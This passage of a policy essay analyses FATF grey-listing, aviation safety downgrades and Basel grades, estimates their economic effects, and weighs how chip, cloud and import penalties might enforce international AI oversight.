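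The plans are specific. According to the FATF's *grey list* (2026), published in June, Bolivia must supervise its estate agents, lawyers and accountants according to risk, punish companies that hide their owners, and prosecute more money laundering. Once a country has substantially completed its plan, the FATF sends a team to check that the reforms are working. By June, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco had reached that stage. The FATF removed all four on 30 October, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports. Bulgaria had spent three years on the list and Congo four.

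The deadlines are less strict than they look. All the deadlines for Cameroon and Haiti had expired by June 2026, but the FATF only encouraged both countries to keep working. Vietnam got a stronger warning in October for slow reform, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

A government that stops cooperating can end up on the black list, but in October 2026 only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on it. The FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, which can include forbidding their banks to open branches. For Myanmar it asks only for *enhanced due diligence*, meaning extra checks on customers and the sources of their money.

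The FATF does not ask for even that for grey-listed countries. According to the June statement, its standards also "do not envisage derisking, or cutting-off entire classes of customers". If grey-listing hurts an economy, that is because banks, investors or governments go further than the FATF asked.

### Why a bank closes an account

Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that if an international body is a credible judge of risk and countries compete for capital, banks and investors may pull back from a country that the body rates badly. This gives the country's government a reason to reform. Morse calls this process *market enforcement*.

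After a listing, extra checks can make an account unprofitable, giving a bank good reason to close it even if it does not suspect any customer. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites a British bank's estimate for *correspondent accounts*, which banks hold for foreign banks so that those banks' customers can pay across borders. Such an account typically cost no more than £2,400 to maintain, but enhanced checks could add between £7,000 and £20,000. If an account earns the bank £10,000, it makes a profit of £7,600 before the listing. Extra checks costing £12,000 would turn that profit into a loss of £4,400.

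The bank also has to consider fines. American regulators' penalties for money-laundering failures peaked at $15 billion in 2014. Much of banks' reaction to a country's listing is automatic, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026). Many banks load official country lists into their compliance software, so a new listing can move a payment from instant processing to a queue for manual review.

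Collin and colleagues found no sign that payments from strictly regulated countries fell most after a listing, and payments from countries with weak rules were more likely to fall. This does not fit very well with the account that banks were reacting to their own regulators. Perhaps banks in strict countries had already dropped their riskiest customers, but nobody has established that.

### How much money stays away

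Unlike Collin and colleagues, who counted payments, later researchers measured how much money moved. Kida and Paetzold's International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), and a study by Lagarda and Verastegui of the Inter-American Development Bank both used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for, such as American interest rates and credit ratings.

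| Study | Data | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly number of payments on the SWIFT bank-messaging network, 2004 to mid-2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received; no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | Bank inflows to 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Down about 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly capital inflows to 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of them listed, 2000–2017 | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
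| Lagarda and Verastegui | Quarterly bank and capital inflows to 86 countries, 45 of them listed, mostly 2005–2022 | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The 7.6% is a share of quarterly GDP, because Kida and Paetzold measured each quarter's inflows against that quarter's GDP. They write only "percent of GDP" in their introduction, which is easy to misread as annual GDP. A country that produces $10 billion a quarter would receive about $760 million less in an affected quarter. Applying the 7.6% to its annual GDP of $40 billion would give about $3 billion, which would be right only if the shortfall lasted all year.

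Lagarda and Verastegui also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published each listing, and found that inflows dropped by 1.2–1.4% of quarterly GDP. When they repeated the calculation with false listing dates, the drop almost disappeared. When countries left the list, inflows recovered by 40–70% of the original fall. This is good evidence that listing itself reduces inflows, because a general economic decline would not normally end when the FATF removes a country from the list. It is not conclusive, since countries leave the list after reforms that might attract investors anyway. The recovery is probably incomplete because a bank that has closed a correspondent account has to spend money to open a new one.

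Other studies have found that listing has little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold describe a 2009 study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect, and a later study of 126 countries that found no significant change in bank inflows. A 2024 re-test of Morse's result, using a more complete record of listings, found no significant link between listing and bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. The proposed explanation was that banks already consult dozens of other lists and buy detailed reports on individual clients, so a warning about a whole country adds little to what they know.

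There are several reasons for the disagreement:

- **Frequency.** A drop that lasts three months is obvious in quarterly data but can vanish in annual totals, which some of the earlier studies used.
- **Period.** The study of tax havens ended in 2007, when banks had much less reason to fear large fines.
- **Timing.** Banks may react while the evaluation is still under way. Kida and Paetzold's estimate ranges from 4.8% to 8.2% of quarterly GDP, depending on how many quarters around the listing they include.
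- **Controls.** Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates become statistically significant only after they account for other influences, so the result depends on having chosen the right ones.

None of this fully explains why Kida and Paetzold's figure is about three times as large as Lagarda and Verastegui's. Lagarda and Verastegui's newer study includes more rich countries, where the effect is smaller, but even its estimate for emerging and developing countries is only about 2.5% for capital inflows. Listings made up only about 0.7% of Kida and Paetzold's observations, so a few volatile countries could have influenced their result. For a developing country, a fall of 1–3% of quarterly GDP seems the most plausible estimate, though the null results mean it could be much smaller.

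Governments may reform even if the true effect of being listed is small, as long as they expect a large one. According to Maslen, the FATF had publicly listed 98 countries and territories by June 2023, and 72 of them had made the necessary reforms. Some reforms did not last. Uganda, for example, left the grey list in November 2017 and was back on it in February 2020.

### Is reform cheaper than staying on the list?

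For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates imply that grey-listing reduces inflows by $130–260 million in an affected quarter, or by $520 million to $1.04 billion if the effect lasts a year. If the quarterly drop is $200 million, $80–140 million of it comes back after the country leaves the list, and $60–120 million a quarter is still missing, at least at first.

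South Africa's spending is a rough guide to the cost of reform. Maslen reports that its government set aside R14 billion, or about $740 million, for agencies that fight financial crime. That was around 0.2% of the country's annual GDP, and the same share of a $40 billion economy is about $80 million. Reform therefore appears to cost much less than a shortfall of $520 million or more.

The lost income is smaller than the missing inflow, because a country has to repay loans and foreign investors take their profits home. If a year's missing investment were $780 million, and would have earned the country 5% more than it cost, the loss would be $39 million a year. On those assumptions, reform takes about two years to pay for itself. The case for reform is stronger in a country with small currency reserves, since a sudden loss of capital could force it to ask the IMF for a rescue. The case is weaker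 if banks and other firms also have to spend heavily on compliance, which the South African figure leaves out.

In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny used the staggered dates of FATF evaluations to estimate the effects of reform besides getting off the list. Stronger policies reduced trade between pairs of countries by 4%, mainly in goods that launderers favour, and raised foreign direct investment by 8%. The evaluations led authorities to detect 37% more money-laundering cases but had no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. Market pressure can therefore change a government's policy even if the policy does little about the underlying crime.

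### Downgrading an aviation authority

Aviation penalties are easier to observe because an aircraft needs permission to land. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly, or want to fly, to the United States. Category 1 means the authority meets ICAO's standards. If the authority falls to Category 2, its country's airlines can keep their existing US flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines must also stop selling seats on those flights under their own flight codes.

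The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 after finding that its aviation authority did not meet several ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States, their most important foreign market, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic, while American airlines remained free to add flights to Mexico. Delta had to take its code off flights operated by its partner Aeromexico. Mexico changed its aviation law, accepted technical help from the FAA, and regained its Category 1 rating in September 2023. Aeromexico soon announced new routes to the United States.

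The airlines were penalised for the failings of an authority they did not run. That is unfair to a well-managed airline, but it also creates a powerful domestic lobby for reform. A Category 2 rating puts much less pressure on a country whose airlines have no plans to fly to the United States, and it does nothing directly for passengers on domestic flights.

The European Union bans airlines outright. Its air safety list can name a single airline or every airline that a country licenses. In June 2025 it covered 169 airlines, 142 of them because the authorities in 17 states supervised them inadequately. The EU can also readmit good airlines while others from the same country remain banned. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 but readmitted four, including Garuda, the national carrier, in 2009, and lifted the last restrictions in 2018. Garuda therefore had a reason to improve without waiting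 for its government, whereas under the American system a good airline's expansion depends on its country's aviation authority.

Governments do not always agree on how to respond to a bad audit. After ICAO found serious problems in Thailand in early 2015, Japan, South Korea and China stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December, while the EU decided against a ban. ICAO withdrew its safety concern in 2017, but Thailand did not regain the US Category 1 rating until 2025.

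### Publicity alone in banking

A poor RCAP grade has no comparable consequences. A host supervisor can refuse a foreign bank if it distrusts the home supervisor, as the Basel Committee's 1992 standards recommend, but it makes that judgement for itself.

The EU has a more systematic penalty. If the European Commission has not recognised a country's bank supervision as equivalent to the EU's, European banks must treat that country's banks as ordinary companies when calculating their own capital. Suppose a French bank lends €100 million to a foreign bank with a risk weight of 30%. At the 8% minimum, it needs €2.4 million of capital. With a weight of 100%, as for an ordinary company without a credit rating, it needs €8 million, so it will charge more or lend elsewhere. But the Commission decides on equivalence, and a bad grade from Basel does not trigger that decision.

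Investors could also demand higher returns from banks in a country with a poor grade. But a review of the national rulebook usually adds little to what they already know from sources such as each bank's accounts and credit rating. European banks did not lose access to any major market because of the EU's "materially non-compliant" grade in 2014. Late adopters of the risk-weight rules will automatically be graded non-compliant in 2028. That will be a clearer test of whether publicity works, because the Committee has announced the grade years in advance.

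### The bystanders

Most people who send money to or from a grey-listed country have nothing to do with crime. Lagarda and Verastegui could not separate lawful payments from criminal ones, but they point out that an effect visible in a country's total capital flows must include much lawful business. The effect was larger in developing countries, where bank inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP, compared with 0.9% in advanced economies.

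De-risking can hurt people even without a listing. Collin and colleagues cite a report by Australia's financial intelligence agency, which found that remittances to Somalia and five Asian countries declined in 2014 and 2015 and attributed this to banks' withdrawal from money-transfer companies. A family in Mogadishu that lives on $200 a month from a relative in Melbourne could lose that income if a bank closes the transfer company's account. The Charity & Security Network, summarising a report by the Center for Global Development, attributes de-risking to mixed messages from the FATF and large fines, and says it has also harmed humanitarian aid.

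Kida and Paetzold found that unexplained flows rose slightly when countries were grey-listed, which suggests that a little of the missing capital had moved to informal channels. A migrant who can no longer use a bank may hand cash to a courier, and the police have no record of it. In such cases the penalty makes money laundering harder to detect.

Strict enforcement in rich countries contributes to the high cost of cross-border payments. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) found that money-laundering risks raise this cost more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. Sending countries may therefore be able to do more about these costs than receiving countries.

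Until June 2026, British banks, lawyers and other regulated firms had to apply enhanced checks to business with anyone established in a grey-listed or black-listed country. Since 30 June, that automatic duty has covered only the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Kenya was on the grey list in June, so a London law firm with a new client in Nairobi no longer has to investigate the source of the client's wealth just because of the address. It must still do so if it finds a high risk in its own assessment, which can take the country into account.

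The change makes British law match what the FATF says about its own list. How much it will help is uncertain, because a bank that fears a fine may keep the old checks voluntarily. The EU still requires extra checks for countries on its own list, which largely follows the FATF's. A London bank that sends payments through Frankfurt may therefore apply the extra checks throughout rather than run two sets of procedures.

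### Import bans, chips and cloud computing

Governments could penalise a country for weak AI oversight by refusing to buy its AI products, sell it chips or rent it computing power. Trager and colleagues' plan for an International AI Organization relies on the first two.

| Penalty | What it can stop | How a country can get round it | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Sales of its AI services abroad | Resellers, private internet connections, downloadable models | Foreign customers |
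| Chip export controls | Growth of its data centres | Smuggling, domestic chips, rented chips abroad | Chip makers, universities and hospitals |
| Cloud restrictions | Training on rented chips | Shell companies and intermediaries | Cloud companies and small customers |

**Import bans** work best on products that have to pass through a checkpoint. A national ban on an online service can be easy to evade, as Italy found with ChatGPT. Its data-protection authority forced OpenAI to block the service there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading internet blocks rose.

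A ban can still cost the developer money, even if many students evade the block, because business customers spend the most on AI and a bank or a hospital will rarely buy an illegal service. If a company earns $4 billion of its $10 billion annual revenue in countries that enforce the ban, and loses nine-tenths of that, it loses $3.6 billion a year.

**Chip controls** take effect slowly, because chips already delivered keep working. Suppose a developer has 100,000 advanced chips and plans to double the number every year. A complete ban would leave it with half the chips it had planned to have after one year and a quarter after two. The penalty eventually becomes severe, but it cannot quickly stop a dangerous training run that fits on the existing chips. A ban also gives the developer's country a strong reason to build its own chip industry, after which the threat of a ban no longer works.

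For years, the simplest way for Chinese companies to get round the American chip controls was to rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, since this did not involve importing them. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who wants advanced AI chips for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it could no longer rent chips abroad at all.

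If that estimate is right, restricting remote access is more powerful than most of the measures banks and airlines face. But the American rule is not a penalty in the FATF's sense, because better AI supervision in China would not earn Chinese companies a licence. Bolivia, by contrast, knows which four problems it has to solve to leave the grey list. A country that sees no way to satisfy the other side will put its effort into evasion or retaliation.

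**Cloud restrictions** are the quickest of the three. A provider can suspend one customer within minutes and restore access once the problem is solved, so governments could target a single reckless developer instead of a whole country. For this to work, the provider has to know who really owns its customers, because a barred developer might rent chips through a new company in a third country, much as launderers use shell companies.

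Such checks could also lead to de-risking. Imagine a start-up in Nairobi that rents $10,000 of computing power a year, on which the provider makes $2,000. If checking its owners costs $3,000, the provider will lose money on an honest customer and may stop serving Kenya. A size threshold would prevent most of this harm. Only developers that rent thousands of chips at a time can train a frontier model, so providers could skip the checks for small customers, as long as they looked for large users who split their orders among many accounts.

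### Who pays, and who escapes

The penalty would also cost companies outside the penalised country. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for H20 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion in that quarter. Companies in this position lobby their own governments to drop the penalty. The target may also retaliate, as China showed in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics. In finance, by contrast, a large bank loses almost nothing by closing a few accounts in a small economy, so market enforcement needs little organisation. Private companies would not abandon a leading AI developer in similar numbers of their own accord, because they have good reason to keep buying its model if it is the best or the cheapest.

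Cutting off a country that only uses AI would be harsh and largely pointless. If Ghana failed an audit because it never collected incident reports, denying chips to its hospitals and universities would punish people who had no influence on the regulator and would make no frontier model safer. Technical help and a deadline would make more sense for such countries, with trade penalties reserved for those whose developers train or export dangerous models.

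Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the largest loophole in any import ban. A single server with eight high-end chips can run many large ones, and a business can rent such a server for perhaps $20–30 an hour. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a user who loses access to a banned service often has a reasonable substitute, possibly from the same developer. A company can also modify and rename a downloaded model, and its customers may then not know where it came from.

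The ban would also hurt developers of open-weight models least, because they earn little from foreign downloads. A penalty on sales therefore has little effect on the models that are hardest to withdraw. Chip and cloud controls would be somewhat more effective, because a developer needs a lot of computing power to train its next model, but they have to take effect before it publishes the weights. An AI regime would need to apply them at the start of a large training run. If auditors had found that a country did not supervise its developers, cloud companies elsewhere would refuse to rent chips to those developers until the country had corrected a specified list of faults.

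## Powerful states and the politics of listing

Somebody has to name a country publicly before cloud companies can turn away its developers. The FATF has more experience of naming countries this way than any comparable body, but it abandoned its first attempt.

### The blacklist of 2000

In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories". Over two years it examined 47 jurisdictions outside its membership against 25 criteria, such as whether banks could open anonymous accounts. It listed 23 of the jurisdictions, including the Cayman Islands, Israel, Indonesia, Nigeria and Russia.

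Most of the listed countries changed their laws quickly. Russia left the list in October 2002 and joined the FATF the following June. Myanmar, the last country on it, left in October 2006. But the small financial centres complained, fairly, that FATF members had judged them by criteria that some members would have failed. A launderer who could no longer hide behind a Caribbean company could still form an anonymous one in Delaware. The International Monetary Fund also wanted assessments to be voluntary, cooperative and the same for every country. When the Fund and the World Bank agreed in 2002 to help assess countries, the FATF stopped adding names to the list.

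The FATF treated its own members differently from non-members, but it sometimes put pressure on them too. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts, and Austria changed its law within months.

In 2009 the G20 leaders asked for a new public list, and the FATF issued the first version in February 2010. Unlike the earlier list, this one could also include FATF members.

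### How a country gets on the list and off it

The work falls to the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), a committee of the FATF, and to its regional *joint groups* of officials. Under the procedures in FATF (2024), a country goes through these steps:

1. **Referral.** The Plenary refers a country to the ICRG if its mutual evaluation crosses any of four thresholds. Any member or regional body's delegation can also nominate a country without waiting for an evaluation, for example because it has seriously weakened its laws.
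2. **Observation.** The country generally has 12 months to carry out the most important actions in its evaluation report. If it completes all or nearly all of them, it never appears on the list.
3. **Action plan.** Otherwise the joint group writes a new plan with deadlines, and the FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment. Once the Plenary adopts the plan, the country is on the grey list.
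4. **Progress reports.** The country reports at every second Plenary, or at every one if it misses most of its deadlines. A country that makes too little progress can face a call for enhanced due diligence and later for countermeasures, which is how it reaches the black list.
5. **Site visit.** When the plan is complete, a team of at least five people visits, normally for two days, and meets a minister, officials and private firms.
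6. **Exit.** If the team finds that the reforms are working and likely to last, the Plenary removes the country.

| What the evaluation measures | Threshold for referral |
|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 15 or more rated partially compliant or non-compliant |
| Six core Recommendations, including the crime of money laundering, customer checks and suspicious-transaction reports | 3 or more rated partially compliant or non-compliant |
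| The 11 outcomes | 9 or more rated low or moderate, at least 2 of them low |
| The 11 outcomes | 6 or more rated low |

The FATF amended its procedures again in June 2026, according to its online introduction to them (FATF 2022), so some details may have changed. Every evaluated country has three years to correct its faults, whether or not the ICRG reviews it (FATF 2022).

Kuwait and Monaco show how long the process takes. In June 2024 the Plenary expressed concern about Kuwait's results and added Monaco to the grey list (Financial Institutions News, 2024). Kuwait joined the list 20 months later, in February 2026. Monaco got a preliminary pass in June 2026 but still had to satisfy the visiting team (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). It left the list in October, after 28 months.

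The effect of the FATF's consensus rule depends on in which bodies members disagree. If the joint group agrees on a proposal, the ICRG and the Plenary can change it only by consensus, so one friendly delegation in the Plenary cannot rewrite it. If all three bodies are split, the status quo stands and a country already under review stays under review, so a hostile delegation can delay its exit. A friendly delegation can delay a new public statement about a country, because each one needs the Plenary's consensus.

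### The shift towards richer countries

Many more countries cross the thresholds than the ICRG can review closely. In October 2024 the FATF changed which ones it deals with first. It now gives priority to FATF members, countries that the World Bank classes as high-income (unless they have two or fewer banks), and countries with more than $10 billion of broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits), up from $5 billion. Other countries wait in a pool, from which the ICRG can still pick any that seem dangerous.

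FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the new round. Its announcement and its procedures differ on how to treat the least developed countries. Under the announcement, the FATF will not give priority to one of these countries unless members agree that it poses a significant risk. Under the procedures, such a country goes to the pool if its broad money exceeds $10 billion and members agree that it does *not* pose a significant risk. Because the FATF works by consensus, a single doubtful member could keep a poor country out of priority review under the first wording and in it under the second.

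In *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, calls on the FATF to set higher standards for the international financial centres that still help illicit money to move. Under the new rules, the FATF reviews those centres first but holds them to the same standards as other countries.

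### Who has been listed

No G7 country has ever been on the FATF's grey list or black list. Japan came closest in June 2014, when the FATF publicly criticised it for failing to correct serious faults found in 2008, including incomplete laws on terrorist financing. The Japanese parliament passed new laws that November.

| Group | Listed since 2010 |
|---|---|
| G7 | None |
| Other FATF members, at the time of listing | Argentina, Greece, Iceland, South Africa and Türkiye (twice) |
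| High-income countries and territories outside the FATF | Among others the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Croatia, Kuwait, Malta, Monaco and the United Arab Emirates |

The grey list changed a good deal in the year to October 2026. At the start of that period, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) recorded the removal of Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa, which left 20 names. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined in February 2026, according to that month's edition of *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The June edition had 22 names, after the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, both of which had left the list in 2018, and removed Algeria and Namibia. On 30 October Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left. The US Treasury's notice, which Newsroom America carried, mentions no additions, so 18 jurisdictions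 remain.

None of the 18 jurisdictions is an FATF member, and only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are high-income by the World Bank's measure. The British Virgin Islands is an overseas territory of the United Kingdom, which took over the FATF's presidency in July 2026. Evaluating jurisdictions separately allowed the FATF to list the territory, but it also means that what the territory's company agents do does not count against Britain's own record.

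The October warning to Vietnam, which Ghosh and Strohecker reported, came even though the country's deputy prime minister had signed a national plan on 26 June to carry out the government's commitments (Lecourrier.vn, *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d’action contre le blanchiment d’argent*, 2026). The FATF gives no credit for a plan until its measures are in force.

Countries outside the FATF have gained a little more say in the process. In February 2026 the Plenary agreed on measures to increase the regional bodies' participation, according to FATF (2026). In June the chairs of these bodies met for the first time as a Global Strategy Group, which advises the FATF but does not make decisions.

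### Pakistan

Critics most often cite Pakistan's listing in June 2018. The United States and Britain proposed it that February, with French and German support. China, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye resisted at first, but according to press reports only Türkiye kept objecting to the end. The main complaint was that Pakistan let groups such as Lashkar-e-Taiba, which carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks, raise money openly.

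Pakistani ministers said India was using the FATF, a technical body, as a political weapon. India's foreign minister gave them some support in July 2021, when he told party colleagues that Pakistan was on the grey list "due to us". By then Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 actions in its first plan, and the FATF had just given it a second plan with seven more.

Pakistan's evaluation results, however, would have led to a referral whatever India thought. In 2019 the Asia/Pacific regional body rated Pakistan partially compliant or non-compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations, and low on 10 of the 11 outcomes. The listing also achieved results that several years of diplomacy had not. Pakistani courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, Lashkar-e-Taiba's founder, of terrorist financing in 2020, and the FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022 after a site visit.

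The sequence still matters because Pakistan was listed 16 months before its evaluation. Powerful members nominated it based on what they knew, and its scores later confirmed the weaknesses. A country with equally bad controls and no powerful enemies would probably have waited for its evaluation. Countries can also worry about future nominations. In June 2026, according to FATF, the Plenary chose Vivek Aggarwal, a former head of India's delegation, as the FATF's vice-president for the following year. His appointment will not reassure Pakistan, although the post gives him no power to list countries.

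### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is a wealthy financial centre and a close partner of the United States, yet the FATF put it on the grey list in March 2022. An evaluation two years earlier had found few money-laundering prosecutions for a place that attracts so much foreign money, gold and property investment. The government set up an office to coordinate reforms, raised fines and cooperated more with foreign investigators. The FATF judged that the country had completed its reform plan and removed it from the list in February 2024.

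Anti-corruption groups thought this was too soon. In May 2024 journalists using leaked property records found that people under sanctions, convicted criminals and fugitives owned homes in Dubai. In April 2024 the European Parliament had rejected a European Commission proposal to take the country off the EU's own high-risk list. The EU removed the country in the summer of 2025, soon after the two began negotiating a trade agreement.

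The critics and the FATF were partly measuring different things. The FATF assessed whether the country had completed its action plan, while the journalists looked at whether dirty money was still there. Property bought in 2015 does not show that controls failed in 2024, although it explains why few people would call Dubai clean. The case counts against the idea that money and good connections keep a country off the list. They may help it leave quickly, but that is hard to prove because a rich government can also hire the investigators and lawyers it needs to complete its plan.

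### Russia, suspended but not listed

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia could no longer attend its meetings but still had to apply the standards and pay its dues. The suspension did not instruct banks elsewhere to treat Russian customers differently.

Ukraine has asked the FATF at successive Plenaries to list Russia. It cites Russia's arms trade with Iran and North Korea, both on the black list, and its use of front companies and cryptocurrency to evade sanctions. Russian officials call the suspension political and say that their controls still meet the standards. Their claim has some formal support, because Russia did fairly well in its 2019 evaluation and was not close to the thresholds. But the FATF does not have to wait for another evaluation, because a delegation can nominate a country that poses a substantial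 threat of financing weapons of mass destruction.

FATF members have not agreed to blacklist Russia. Press reports have named China and India among those that resisted, and Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Russia had threatened India's defence and energy deals if India did not help it avoid listing. Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended* reports that the October 2024 Plenary instead kept Russia's membership suspended and warned all jurisdictions to watch for ways around the measures against it. The suspension was still in force in June 2026.

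The European Union put Russia on its own high-risk list in December 2025 without waiting for consensus. European banks now block accounts and check clients with Russian passports more often, according to Daily News' *Європейські банки позбуваються російських клієнтів* (2026), which the Ukrainian site published for a partner. This is thin evidence, but EU law does require extra checks for countries on the list. The listing affects customers of European banks but leaves Russia's payments through China and India largely untouched.

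### The leased aircraft

ICAO dealt with Russia differently. Russian airlines had more than 400 foreign-owned aircraft, worth about $10 billion, when Western sanctions ended the leases in early 2022. Many were registered in Bermuda, which suspended their airworthiness certificates in March because it could no longer inspect them. Russia let the airlines keep the aircraft and put them on its own register, often while they were still registered abroad. Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two countries.

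ICAO declared a significant safety concern about Russia in June 2022. Russia replied that it was looking after the aircraft and that sanctions had left it no choice. Unlike an FATF listing, the declaration did not need the agreement of states friendly to Russia, because a committee of ICAO staff decides whether the evidence justifies one. ICAO also had a much narrower question to settle. It had to establish whether aircraft were on two registers, whereas investigators can disagree for years about whether a country tolerates terrorist financing.

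The European Union also reacted, banning about 20 Russian airlines in April 2022, and the United States downgraded Russia's aviation authority. China did not join the sanctions, but its airports and citizens faced the same risk as other countries', and it reportedly closed its airspace to foreign-owned aircraft that Russia had re-registered without the proper papers.

Russian airlines did not return the aircraft, and most kept flying inside Russia. But the airlines wanted to use some of them abroad without fear of seizure, so they began to pay for them. In September 2023 AerCap, the largest leasing company, received $645 million for 17 aircraft that Aeroflot had been using. Court cases, sanctions and insurers' demands also encouraged such settlements, so ICAO deserves only part of the credit. ICAO's concern was still unresolved at the end of 2024. The penalty made it harder to use the aircraft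 abroad, but it could not protect passengers on flights within Russia.

### Is the list biased?

Five of the 98 jurisdictions that the FATF had publicly listed by June 2023 were members at the time. The FATF then had 37 member countries and territories, and roughly 165 others took part through regional bodies:

members: 5 ÷ 37 ≈ 14%

non-members: 93 ÷ 165 ≈ 56%

A non-member was therefore about four times as likely to have been listed. This gap alone does not prove bias. FATF members are mostly rich countries with long-established regulators, and they may simply have had better results. If listings follow measured deficiencies, the unlisted powers should be below the thresholds and the listed countries above them:

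| Country and year of evaluation | Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant (of 40) | Outcomes rated low or moderate (of 11) | Grey-listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | 10 | 3 | No |
| China, 2019 | 18 | 8 | No |
| South Africa, 2021 | 20 | 11 | Yes, in 2023 |
| Pakistan, 2019 | 30 | 11 | Yes, in 2018 |

The thresholds at the time were 20 Recommendations or nine outcomes. China fell only two ratings short of the first and one short of the second, so the results fit the rule. When the Plenary debates ratings, a large country can send more lawyers and has more allies present. Outsiders cannot tell whether that made a difference for China. Its 18 poor ratings would be enough for a referral under the current threshold of 15, so its next evaluation will be a better test of the rule.

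Researchers have studied the effects of listing much more than how the FATF chooses which countries to list. A convincing study would compare countries with nearly equal scores and test whether alliances or trade predict which of them the FATF lists. There are few such cases, so a real bias could be hard to detect.

In a 2011 IMF working paper covering 161 countries, Concepción Verdugo Yepes found low compliance overall and criticised the ratings for ignoring how much laundering risk each country faces. In 2016 the United States was non-compliant on four of the 40 Recommendations, which concern company ownership and the duties of professions such as lawyers and estate agents. These failures count the same as they would for Iceland, although far more foreign money goes through American companies. The 2025 Financial Secrecy Index, published by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, takes size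 into account and ranks the United States first, followed by Switzerland and Singapore. None of the three has been on the grey list. The index reflects the group's own choice of weights, but the shell-company experiment described earlier also found weaker checks in rich countries than in tax havens.

In 2025 the United States exempted domestic companies from ownership reporting, a decision that is harder to explain away. Any delegation may nominate a country for review if it has "substantially backtracked", yet no review of the United States has become public. The Plenary may re-rate a country that regresses on one of the six core Recommendations, but company ownership is not among them. For other subjects, it may only ask the country to correct the problem in its next reports.

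The bias in the FATF's listings is more likely to come from what the standard counts, and from governments' reluctance to nominate a country that could retaliate, than from listing countries simply because they are weak. That last explanation goes too far, given most listed countries' scores and the listing of the United Arab Emirates.

### When the strongest states are the ones to list

The FATF has postponed the question of whether to list powerful states, but an AI regime could not. The FATF can do useful work in Bulgaria or Kenya while it leaves the United States alone, because money launderers use many countries. Frontier AI is far more concentrated, so a list that could never include the United States or China would miss most of the danger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it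 tracked, and China about 15%. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, about three months behind the best closed ones.

Penalties would also be hard to impose on the United States. A grey-listed country suffers because it needs banks in stronger economies. If auditors found American supervision inadequate, the chip designers and cloud companies expected to enforce the penalties would mostly be American, and the US government would have to order them to stop serving American customers.

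The United States and China would be unlikely to join a body that could list them against their will. If the body decided by consensus, as FATF does, each could block a public statement about itself. The body could avoid this veto by having staff make a factual finding, as ICAO does, or by using an automatic trigger like the one the Basel Committee has set for 2028. For example, an AI body might announce, without a vote, that a government had missed the deadline for its incident reports. Publicity worked on Japan in 2014, when its government already wanted to be a respectable member. The long American delay on Basel III suggests that publicity does much less when domestic companies oppose the rules.

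President Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 leave a little room for cooperation. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A government with this view would not let foreign auditors examine its regulator, but it might accept a limit that applied equally to China.

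### A bargain between two governments

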